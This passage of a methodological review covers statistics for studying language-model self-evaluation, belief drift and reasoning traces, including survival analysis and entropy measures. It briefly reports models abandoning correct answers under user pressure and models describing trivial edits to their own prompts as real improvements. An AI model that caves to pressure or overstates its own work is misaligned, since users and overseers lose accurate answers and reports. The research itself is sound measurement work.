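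Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derived the bias and a way to correct it. They credit Claude Opus 4.8 with spotting it during a search for bugs, though its proposed fix was incomplete. Their correction uses a third rating, taken one round before the other two. Its noise is independent of the noise in the later ratings, so it can predict the change without creating the false link:

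corrected M = Cov(change, earlier rating) / Cov(first rating, earlier rating)

In a simulation of 300 runs with a perfectly rational reasoner and noisy ratings, the ordinary score was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts. The corrected score was 0.002, and its confidence interval included zero.

Akke and colleagues applied the correction to five language models that chose laboratory experiments in several rounds and received the results of each round. The corrected scores were still negative at every step, which the researchers interpret as overreaction to new data. This does not necessarily contradict the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because the models in their study reasoned further without receiving new evidence.

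They also used a test from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how far a distribution moves with how much more certain it becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational reasoner, movement equals the drop in uncertainty on average. In the running example, movement is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, while uncertainty falls from 0.54 to 0.18, a drop of 0.36. Movement smaller than the drop in uncertainty would suggest entrenchment if the pattern held over many questions, but a single pair of rounds shows very little. Sampling noise affects this test too. With ten judgements per round, it accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.14 movement.

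With only two rounds, there is no earlier rating to use for the correction. The experimenter can instead take several ratings in the first round and split them in half, using one half as the starting point for the change and the other as the predictor, so they share no noise. Averaging also reduces the false slope. In the example, using the mean of ten independent ratings as the first rating would shrink the slope from −0.2 to −0.024. Neither method removes the effect of the scale's limits, since a rating near 1 has little room to rise.

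Regression to the mean also affects experiments that don't compute a Martingale Score. Suppose a model's average rating is 0.6, and an experimenter asks it to reconsider only the answers it rated 0.9. With the noise in the example, the expected second rating is 0.84 even if reconsidering has no effect. The experimenter can avoid this false drop in confidence by using one set of ratings to select the answers and a fresh set as the baseline.

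## Following self-evaluation over many rounds

Two rounds can show that a self-evaluation has changed, but not what pattern the change follows. A rise in confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 may be the start of a steady climb, one step in an alternation between two values, or the last change before the ratings level off. With ten or twenty rounds, an experimenter can tell these patterns apart by comparing each round with the one before it, the one two rounds back, and the first.

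| Pattern | Example ratings (0 to 9) | Change from last round | Change over two rounds | Distance from first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | 4, 6, 8, 8, 7, 8 | Shrinks to the noise floor | Shrinks to the noise floor | Levels off |
| Drift | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | Small | Small | Keeps growing |
| Alternation | 4, 8, 4, 8, 4, 8 | Large | Near zero | Swings |
| Repetition | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Zero | Zero | Zero |

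Drift is easy to miss when comparing only neighbouring rounds. A rise of 0.02 per round is far below the smallest detectable change of 0.14 for two single ratings, but it adds up to 0.16 over eight rounds. Averaging across rounds hides alternation because the ups and downs cancel out. In the two-state model of self-correction, alternation occurs when a model is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to keep a right one. Ratings that have settled still vary by about the noise floor, so a series that varies less than that suggests the model is copying its earlier ratings, especially if the prompt contains them.

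### A starting level and a slope for each conversation

Suppose an experimenter records a confidence rating in each of ten rounds in twenty conversations. Some conversations start high and others low, and some may rise while others fall. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each conversation i its own line:

rating = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × round + noise

Here a and b are the average starting level and slope, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the conversation's deviations from them.

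Leaving out separate slopes for each conversation makes the evidence for a trend look stronger than it is. With an SEM of 0.05, the slope of one conversation estimated from ten rounds has a standard error of 0.0055. If the true slopes also vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average slope over twenty conversations has a standard error of 0.0026. Fitting the same slope to every conversation would give a standard error of only 0.0014. An average rise of 0.004 per round would then appear to be 1.6 standard errors from zero with separate slopes, but 2.8 with a single slope, which looks like a clear trend.

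The average slope can also hide opposite trends. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual questions up to 20 times. They tracked a drift index that combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical properties, and fitted a line to each question's series. The average slope was upward (0.0509 per round), but 121 of the 189 series were flat or falling. The size of the average is also hard to interpret, because at that rate the index would rise by 0.5 in ten rounds, whereas their plots show it levelling off below 0.44 after three to five rounds.

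The experimenter should plot the ratings before fitting a straight line, because a line suits steady drift but not ratings that level off or alternate between values. If the language model has its earlier ratings in context, noise in one round can carry over to the next, and the statistical analysis needs a term for this. Even a well-measured drift in self-reports may not match any drift in the language model's internal states.

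### Time until the first inconsistency

Another way to summarise a series is to record when it first breaks, for example when the model first contradicts its original verdict. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can do this without discarding the series that never break. The hazard h(t) is the chance that the first inconsistency occurs in round t if none has occurred before. The chance of getting past round t without an inconsistency is

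S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose 20 of 100 series break in round 1, a hazard of 0.20. Of the remaining 80, 8 break in round 2, a hazard of 0.10. Another 12 then end because they reach a length limit. Of the 60 left, 6 break in round 3, again a hazard of 0.10. Survival after three rounds is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65. The 12 series that ended early are "censored", meaning that nobody knows when they would have broken. They still count in the hazards for rounds 1 and 2. Leaving them out entirely would give 54/88, or 0.61, which is too low.

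*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used this method to study how models respond to pressure from users. The study covered 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation began with a question the model had answered correctly, followed by up to eight challenges. In some challenges the user only asked whether the model was sure, while in others the user insulted it, claimed expertise or suggested a wrong answer. The event was the first wrong answer, so the study measured answers under pressure rather than self-evaluations.

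The hazard rose when a user's message differed sharply in meaning from the previous one, as measured by the distance between their embeddings. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7. If that figure refers to a full unit of distance, an extra 0.2 of distance would raise the hazard by 36%. However, the messages came from eight fixed templates, so the distance depended heavily on which templates followed each other, and some templates may be more persuasive than others.

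The evidence that cumulative drift, the total distance covered so far, protects a model is weak. Cumulative drift seemed to lower the hazard, and in one type of model it lengthened the time until the first error by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models adapt to gradual change. But the total grows with every turn, so longer conversations accumulate more of it, whatever the reason they last. The paper also contradicts this finding by describing the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations.

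They also tested whether such models could warn of an error in advance. Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed. Their monitor raised an alert before the error in 76% of these, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of the other 52. About 87% of the conversations with an alert therefore went on to fail, compared with 63% of all test conversations.

In a survival analysis of self-evaluations, the event could be the first verdict that differs from the one in round 1. Sampling noise alone will eventually produce one. If a model's probability of saying "right" stays at 0.9, a series that starts with "right" has a hazard of 0.10 in every later round, and more than half of such series will include a different verdict within seven more rounds. The experimenter should therefore estimate a second survival curve from fresh conversations in which nothing has changed, and treat only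 the difference between the curves as evidence of change.

### Choosing a stopping rule in advance

Checking the results after every round and stopping as soon as they look significant causes false alarms. If an experimenter tests the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, an unchanged model will appear to have changed about 19% of the time. Using a threshold of about 0.01 each time brings the rate back to 5%.

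Many loops instead stop when the output stops changing, but this rule has to account for the noise floor. Suppose a loop stops after three successive changes of less than 0.01 in a confidence rating. If the SEM is 0.05 and ratings can take any value, a model whose underlying rating is constant would meet this condition in only about one in 500 sets of three changes. If the limit were 0.14, the loop would stop after the first three changes more than 80% of the time, even with the rating drifting by 0.02 per round. It is more reliable to average several ratings per round and compare the latest average with one from several rounds earlier.

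Sahoo and colleagues set several stopping rules in advance and ended the loop at the first one that applied. The loop stopped if quality changed by less than 0.01 for three consecutive rounds, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains or the drift index exceeded a threshold from a calibration run, if a round satisfied none of the constraints, or if it reached the maximum number of rounds. The rules are a useful template, but the paper reports their results inconsistently. It gives the share of tasks that converged, 173 of 189, as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The correct percentage is 91.5%, but a figure caption puts the share that did not converge at 72.5%. A report should state how many series ended under each rule and treat those that reached the maximum as censored.

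### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also decide when to stop. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to edit their own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself and wrote an evaluation. It then either adopted the draft and began another round or declared convergence, which ended the run.

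The runs had three modes. In freedom mode, the model had no assigned goal. In happiness mode, it had to create a happier version of itself. In improvement mode, it had to create a better version, and could decide what "better" meant. Each model ran three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs, normally limited to 20 versions each. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still did not declare convergence.

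| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts rejected | Audit: new better / old better / no reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 44% | Not audited |
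| GPT-4o | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The middle columns show how many runs ended with a declaration of convergence. Both Claude models declared it in every run, and GPT-4o in one of nine. Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model, but the mode mattered a great deal for the four non-Claude models, which declared convergence in 9 of 12 runs in freedom mode, 3 of 12 in happiness mode and 1 of 12 in improvement mode. The 23 runs without a declaration are censored, because they reached the limit on versions or text length, or because Stroganov stopped them.

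In one happiness run, GPT-4o drifted from explaining that it did not experience emotions in the human sense to writing "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". Gemini cycled through personas such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, each criticising the one before. The same personas usually returned after four or five versions, so comparing each version only with the previous one would suggest endless change. In improvement mode, Grok came close to repeating itself. It called one new version "a genuine step forward", although the only change was the addition of "health literacy" to a list.

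Stroganov then checked whether the changes adopted in improvement mode were real improvements. For a sample of these changes, each model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The model then chose the better answer without being shown which prompt had produced which answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

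Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new version in 7 of 10 comparisons and the old one in 1. Most of the new version's wins came from the first edit, which replaced an empty prompt. The two Claude models made only three later edits between them. In the six comparisons of those edits, the new version won two, the old version won two, and two showed no reliable preference. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version in 8 comparisons and the new one in 3, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

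GPT-4o's choice depended on the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. Stroganov takes this to mean that its edits did not noticeably change its answers. But if GPT-4o had been guessing between equally good answers, about half of its choices would have agreed across the two orders by chance. Since none did, it seems to have consistently favoured one position, and a judge with such a strong bias could overlook real differences. An independent judge could help settle whether the edits made a noticeable difference.

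The audit compares the versions that a model adopted, so a model that stops after one or two versions leaves almost nothing to compare. Stroganov acknowledges that the method is "close to silent about models that stop". The audit therefore doesn't show that the models that declared convergence had found the best version, or even a stable one.

A declaration of convergence is a self-evaluation. It shows that the model chose to stop, but not that another round would have left the prompt unchanged or failed to improve it. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 50 words to 8 and then declared convergence. This was proportionally the largest cut of the run, so the text had not settled. The models also had weak evidence for their decisions. In 631 notes and declarations from improvement mode, they never considered that a difference between two versions might be noise, and no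 model reran a test to find out. To check a declaration, an experimenter would have to continue the run for several more rounds and compare the resulting answers with the noise floor.

### Does revision without new information go anywhere?

Stroganov's models could test their drafts in conversation, but those in *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) mostly had only their previous text to work with. The study ran 144 sequences of ten iterations at temperature 0.7, with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each working on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. At each iteration, the model received its last output and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. Half of the sequences included one outside check at the third iteration, such as running a calculation or verifying a fact.

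The main measure was the normalised edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the next, divided by the length of the longer text. Without the outside check, the average distance fell from 0.193 in the first two iterations to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the check, the distance rose from 0.148 just before it to 0.190 just after, an increase of 28%.

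DeVilling concludes that a model revising its own text without outside evidence approaches a fixed point without becoming more accurate, and calls this a structural limit of such models. The data support a weaker claim. Only 9 of 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences met the paper's own criterion for a plateau, an average distance below 0.05 over three iterations. The prompt's instruction not to add information also limits how much the text can change, which may explain some of the decline. DeVilling did not measure how much two revisions of the same text differ at temperature 0.7, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.087 is noise.

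Edit distance is also a poor measure of progress. Changing "The answer is 42." to "The answer is 43." gives a distance of 1/17, or about 0.06, even if it fixes the only error. Completely rewording a wrong answer would score much higher. The increase after the outside check therefore shows that new input changed the text, but not whether the answer improved. DeVilling says that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly without the check, but gives no figures.

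Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest independent test is by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, who asked GPT-5.5 to revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At temperature 0, the average edit distance fell from 0.059 in the first revision to 0.0003 in the last. At the default temperature, the distance followed the curve

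distance ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

In this formula, each revision removes about 60% of the remaining distance above a floor of 0.007. At that temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 56% were unchanged in the final revision. A single round without changes is therefore weak evidence that a text has settled.

These results support DeVilling's finding that revisions shrink, but not the claim that they achieve nothing. For ten of the abstracts, Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision, and it preferred the tenth revision every time. It judged clarity, style and faithfulness to the original, so the comparison doesn't show whether repeated revision fixes wrong answers. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that self-correction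 gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises, and adds that internal feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. Repeated self-revision can therefore improve an answer's wording without correcting its errors.

### Telling the procedure from the model

A series of self-ratings may settle because of the model or because of how the experimenter runs the loop. Suppose a model rates its confidence from 0 to 9, and the experimenter tracks the running average of all its ratings. In round 20, a new rating can move that average by at most 9/20, or 0.45, so the average will appear to settle even if the ratings are random.

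Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, proposes a test for whether a result reflects the model or the procedure. The experimenter first varies the model while holding the procedure fixed, then varies the procedure while holding the model fixed. If the result changes with only one of them, it reflects that one.

The test came out of a mistake that looked for four months like a discovery about language models. Vera Zúñiga arranged tokens in a ring and had a language model repeatedly replace each one, based only on its nearest neighbours. When the temperature fell below about 0.44, the ring abruptly froze. The critical temperature could be measured to three decimal places, and the change matched a type of phase transition known from physics.

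The frozen state was mostly one token, the line break, which filled 81 of 96 positions at a temperature of 0.02. When the model Pythia-410m always chose the most likely token, 18 of 24 random starting points led to the line break, which then kept reproducing itself. Adding a single beginning-of-text marker reduced the share of the most common token from 74% to 24%. The freezing disappeared with four neighbours on each side instead of two. It also did not occur in models trained to fill in missing words, the task that the ring requires.

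GPT-2 medium did not freeze under the original procedure either. The transition therefore depended on the combination of model and procedure, so attributing it to the procedure alone is a slight simplification. It was not a general property of language models, because small changes to the set-up removed it.

Other measurements from the ring did describe the model. Vera Zúñiga ran two rings that differed in one token, using the same random numbers for both, and measured how fast the difference grew. Under the same procedure, this growth rate changed from negative to positive as Pythia-410m trained. Across ten models, however, it varied by only 0.051, while changing the number of neighbours and the temperature moved it between 0.122 and 0.804. The growth rate is therefore useful for following one model through training but not for comparing models. The share of the most common token was better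 for comparing models because it ranked them similarly under six versions of the procedure.

The ring differs greatly from ordinary text generation, in which a model never goes back to replace a token. When Vera Zúñiga inserted a wrong token into ordinary generation, the difference persisted in every trial. The ring's results therefore don't apply to self-evaluation loops, but the test does, because it only requires being able to vary the model and the procedure separately.

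Stroganov's runs already provide part of such a test, with the mode as the procedure that varies. In improvement mode, the Claude models declared convergence in 6 of 6 runs and the other models in 1 of 12, so the result depends on the model. It also depends on the procedure, since Grok-4 declared convergence in all six freedom and happiness runs but in no improvement run. A claim that Grok-4 converges is therefore incomplete without the mode. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only three runs for each combination of model and mode. All the runs used the same tools and temperature, so they can't show whether either affects convergence.

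Neither of the two revision studies can show whether the model or the loop determines how quickly revisions settle. DeVilling compared three models but kept the instruction not to add information, and Wu and colleagues varied the temperature but used only one model for the revisions.

An experimenter could run several models in a self-evaluation loop under at least two procedures, such as showing the model only its last rating or its whole history of ratings. Each combination of model and procedure needs enough repeated runs to estimate its noise floor. If every model's ratings settle after four rounds when it is shown its history, but keep drifting when it is shown only its last rating, the settling comes from the procedure. If one model's ratings settle under both procedures and another's drift under both, the difference comes from the models.

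## Measuring uncertainty and repetition in the reasoning between self-evaluations

A series of ratings records the model's verdict in each round, but not the reasoning behind it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, in text called a reasoning trace. If a model rereads its earlier answer, reasons about it for two pages and concludes that the answer is right, the trace may show steady progress towards that verdict, a verdict fixed from the first line, or the same doubt repeated twenty times. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to measure uncertainty and repetition in the trace.

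### Three kinds of entropy

Next-token entropy describes how uncertain the model is about the token it writes next:

H_token = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. If the next sentence starts with "So" with a probability of 0.4, "But" with 0.3 and "Wait" with 0.3, the next-token entropy is 1.09 nats.

Answer entropy describes how uncertain the final answer still is after k steps of reasoning:

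H_k = −Σ p_k(a) ln p_k(a)

where p_k(a) is the probability that the model ends with answer a if it continues from that point. The experimenter estimates it by sampling several continuations and counting their answers, after grouping them by meaning if they are free text. The answer may be a number or a verdict on earlier work. If three continuations end in "right", one in "unsure" and one in "wrong", the answer entropy is 0.95 nats. The sequence of these values over the steps is the entropy trajectory.

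Step-type entropy describes how varied the steps are. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, sort steps into 13 types, such as restating the problem, recalling a definition, exploring and verifying. If q(t) is the share of steps that have type t, then

H_type = −Σ q(t) ln q(t)

A trace might have eight steps: restate, calculate, verify, calculate, verify, calculate, verify, conclude. Its step-type entropy is 1.26 nats, compared with a maximum of ln 13, or 2.56. This figure ignores order, so it would be the same if all three calculations came before the three verifications. The entropy of the next type given the current one depends on order. It is 0.27 nats for the alternating trace and 0.55 for the reordered one, because in the alternating trace a verification follows every calculation.

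One of these entropies can be high while another is low. In the first example, "So", "But" and "Wait" might all lead to the verdict "right", so the answer entropy would be 0 even though the next word is uncertain. Conversely, if two candidate digits in a calculation have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the next-token entropy is only 0.33 nats, but the choice of digit may decide the final answer. A trace can also contain many types of step while the verdict stays the same. A claim that a model's "entropy fell" while it reasoned is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which distribution it refers to.

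### Why length is a poor measure of complexity

The number of tokens or steps is easy to count, and longer traces might seem to reflect harder problems or more careful thought. Length does rise with difficulty when the tests differ greatly. Belkhiter and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote 14 steps per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 469 on AIME, a mathematics competition.

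Length also depends on the model. On the same GSM8K problems, two other models averaged 24 and 40 steps. A trace can also grow without making progress. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared after a third of the steps on average, and a model stuck in a loop can keep writing until it reaches the length limit. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers that warn against reading the intermediate text as a faithful sign of progress or difficulty.

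Length can distort other measures too. A trace with twenty steps has more chances than one with four to show a rise in entropy, a repeated step or the word "wait", so raw counts of these events partly measure length. Dividing by the number of steps helps, but comparing traces of similar length is safer because the rate of an event may change as a trace gets longer.

### Counting the rises in answer entropy

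Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether the path of the answer entropy predicts a correct answer. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes one solution at a temperature of 0.1.
2. The experimenter cuts the solution into steps, usually at markers such as "Step 2:".
3. After each step, the model writes five continuations at a temperature of 0.7, and a program reads the final number from each.
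4. The experimenter computes the entropy of the five numbers.
5. The experimenter counts the rises, meaning the steps at which entropy goes up by more than 0.01 nats.

For example, the entropies 1.33, 0.95, 0.67, 0.50 and 0 contain no rise, while 0.95, 0.50, 0.95, 0.67 and 0 contain one.

In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, 68.8% of the 221 traces with no rise ended in a correct answer, compared with 46.8% of the 79 traces with at least one rise. The gap is 21.9 points (95% interval 9.5 to 34.3). The absence of a rise separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.59, so it is an informative but weak signal.

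The paper's failure analysis gives 42 as the number of traces with a rise that ended correctly, but 42 is the number that ended incorrectly. The correct number is 37, which is 46.8% of the 79 traces with a rise. It is also the difference between the paper's total of 189 correct traces and the 152 correct traces without a rise.

The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06, compatible with zero). Correct traces had a slightly smaller average drop (0.59 nats) than incorrect ones (0.68). This may be partly because a model that starts out nearly certain has little entropy to lose. A drop from 1.33 to 0.67 is also about as large as a drop from 0.67 to 0, although only the second ends in agreement.

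Zhao then ran the same model on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems.

| Rises in the trace | GSM8K: traces | GSM8K: correct | MATH-500: traces | MATH-500: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

Accuracy was higher for traces without a rise than for the rest, by 11.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 33.3 on MATH-500. In the pilot, the size of the largest rise gave no further information about correctness. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, another small model, the accuracy gap was 34.7 percentage points on 300 GSM8K problems.

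The pilot probably overstates the gap for Qwen on GSM8K. Three further runs with different random seeds, each on 300 problems, had gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points. Their mean of 9.1 is close to the 11.5 points on the full set. The model solved 63% of the pilot's problems but about 89% of the full set, a difference far too large to come from randomly sampling 300 problems. Something other than the choice of problems must have differed, and the paper does not explain what.

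### What a rise may be measuring

Entropy can rise from sampling noise alone. Suppose the model's answer probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 throughout a trace. Entropy will still rise from one set of five samples to the next about 33% of the time. With five measurements, roughly the average number in the pilot, only 9.5% of such traces would show no rise. But a trace in which all five samples agree after every step always passes, because the rule only requires that entropy doesn't rise. The count of rises therefore partly depends on whether the model was ever unsure.

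The share of traces without a rise fell from 84% with three samples per step to 74% with five and 70% with ten, although the run with ten samples covered only 212 problems. This could be because more samples make smaller fluctuations visible, and each of them counts as a rise. The accuracy gap stayed between 21 and 23 points.

Two of the robustness checks were almost certain to pass. Zhao reports that the results do not change for any tolerance up to 0.10 nats. But five readable answers can produce only seven different entropies, and the closest two differ by 0.105, so tolerances up to 0.10 make almost no difference. The Miller–Madow correction cannot reverse the order of two entropies, because among sets of five answers, those with more distinct answers always have the higher entropy.

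Other checks are more persuasive. After controlling for trace length, question length and agreement among three separate solutions, traces without a rise in entropy still had 2.4 times the odds of being correct. Agreement after the first step was a weak predictor (AUROC 0.55), so initial certainty alone doesn't explain the result. The paper doesn't include a comparison with the average entropy over all the steps, which would show whether the order of the values matters. An experimenter could also sample each step twice and count how many rises appear in both sets.

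Ranking the pilot's traces from shortest to longest did about as well as ranking them by monotonicity. The area under the curve of errors against the share of questions answered was 0.310 for length and 0.311 for monotonicity, where lower is better. Entropy never rose in 73.7% of the questions. When each method was used to choose that share of questions to answer, accuracy was 68.8% for the entropy method, 65.6% for length, and 70.6% for agreement among three sampled full solutions. Sampling used 831 tokens per problem, while Zhao gives a figure of about 1,500 for the entropy method. Since simpler methods predict errors as well or better, the main reason to use the trajectory is to find where in a trace the uncertainty arises.

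Direct self-evaluation did worse. Of the answers selected by a yes-or-no version of P(True), 63.3% were correct, compared with 63.0% of all answers. For this model, the path of the sampled answers contained information about errors that was missing from its yes-or-no evaluations.

Trace length may also explain another result in the paper. Zhao converted the average token probability of each step into a confidence, and its calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Only long traces have an eighth step, and long traces were less often correct. Average confidence barely changed between steps, so the error would rise even if the confidence in each individual trace were equally good at every step. Comparing steps within the same set of long traces would avoid this problem.

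### When falling entropy means progress

Like the entropy of verdicts, answer entropy doesn't show which answer is most probable. If only two answers are possible, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats when the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but also when that probability drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues state the condition under which falling entropy tracks correctness. They define the gain of a step as the logarithm of the right answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before it:

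gain = ln(p_after / p_before)

The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption holds if the average gain is positive across the steps that reduce answer entropy, even if some of those steps have negative gains. In the example, the gain is ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 for the good step and ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 for the bad one. If these were the only two kinds of step, more than 77% would have to be good for the assumption to hold, because the logarithm makes the loss from a bad step more than three times as large as the gain from a good one.

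They argue that training determines whether the condition holds. A model trained only to continue text can learn that a line of reasoning usually leads to a certain answer, whether or not that answer is right. Training on worked solutions with correct answers links the reasoning to correctness, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can strengthen the link. They prove that a model that copies its training distribution closely enough preserves the connection between reasoning and the answer that follows it, but they do not prove that any kind of training makes the condition hold.

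To test the idea, they ran 16 open models on four sets of questions. At regular points in each trace, they sampled 16 continuations and estimated the answer entropy and the right answer's surprisal (−ln p, where p is the answer's probability). They computed the correlation between the two within each trace. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls.

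| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: instruction-tuned | MATH algebra: base | MATH algebra: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in every row, though it was already high in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers also fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K solutions and measured the correlation during training. It went from negative to positive, which is better evidence that training affects the correlation than a comparison of finished models.

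However, the correlation may largely reflect accuracy. With two possible answers, entropy and the right answer's surprisal rise and fall together when the right answer's probability is above one half, and move in opposite directions when it is below. A model that usually favours the right answer will therefore have a positive average correlation, regardless of what its reasoning adds. Training may strengthen the correlation mainly because trained models are right more often. Either way, falling entropy is a good sign on questions the model usually gets right, but not on questions that mislead it.

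For DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, a small model trained for long reasoning, the correlation was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the negative values on MATH to problems beyond the models' abilities. Their limit of 600 tokens per generation is another possible cause. A similar distilled model in the study by Belkhiter and colleagues wrote about 3,800 tokens per problem on MATH-500. Continuations that are cut off before reaching an answer all fall into the category for unreadable answers. If most are cut off, entropy drops towards 0 and the right answer looks improbable, even if the model would have found it with a higher limit.

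### Did the reasoning change the answer?

An experimenter can also track the model's confidence in one answer through the trace by plotting, after each step, the share of samples that match the trace's final answer. A curve of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 suggests that the third and fourth steps moved the model to its final answer. If the curve starts at 1.0 and stays there, the model was already giving that answer after the first step, and the rest of the trace did not change it. The same method works for a verdict on earlier work. A sample taken before the first step shows what the verdict would have been without the reasoning, and the tests for comparing two rounds apply to the difference between that verdict and the final one.

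The curve depends on how the experimenter obtains the answers. Letting the model continue its reasoning shows where it would probably end up, while interrupting it to ask for an answer shows the answer it would give at that moment. After the first step of a calculation, five continuations might all reach the right number, but five immediate answers might all be guesses.

Zhao let the model continue for at most 150 tokens. Solutions averaged 235 tokens over about five steps, so a typical solution still had nearly 190 tokens left after the first step. Many early continuations may therefore have stopped mid-calculation, and the program may have read an intermediate number as the answer. High entropy early in a trace could partly come from this limit.

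Belkhiter and colleagues interrupted three models after every step and asked for their current best answer. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared after a third of the steps on average. The models changed their answer often before that point and less often afterwards. Accuracy peaked at the step where the right answer first appeared, then fell before the end of the trace because some of the later reasoning temporarily moved the models away from that answer.

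The step after which a model's answer no longer changes is a better estimate of when it settled on that answer than the step where the right answer first appears. A model that guesses at random after every step on a question with four options will first give the right answer after four steps on average. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote about 187 steps per question on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so even random guessing would usually produce the right answer very early in the reasoning. Using the point where the answer stops changing also works for wrong answers and for self-reports, which have no answer key.

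Adding text to the reasoning might change the curve regardless of what the text says. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tokens of the reasoning so far, which keeps its length the same. On 100 GSM8K problems, the correlation between entropy and the right answer's surprisal fell from 0.74 to about 0 for the tuned Qwen2.5-3B, and from 0.80 to 0.02 for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled. So the order of the text matters, not just its length. But shuffled text is unlike anything a model normally reads, so it may disrupt the answer for other reasons. A gentler test would replace a single step with a readable but irrelevant one of the same length.

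### Stagnation and changes in the kinds of step

A trace stagnates when further steps add no new claims and leave the answer unchanged. It loops when it returns to something it has already covered. Suppose the eight steps of a trace contain the claims A, B, C, B, C, B, C and D. Four steps return to an earlier claim, so the return rate is 0.5. If the sampled answers are the same from the third step to the seventh, the trace also stagnates for four steps, from the fourth to the seventh. Both counts require comparing what the steps mean, because two steps labelled "verification" may check different things.

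To see how the types of step change, Belkhiter and colleagues compared two groups. They call restating the problem and recalling definitions "constructive", and verification and final conclusions "evaluative". Their ratio is

R = constructive steps so far / (constructive + evaluative steps so far)

R is 0.75 when there are six constructive steps and two evaluative steps. R stayed high until the correct answer first appeared and dropped soon after. Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that models move from building an answer to checking it.

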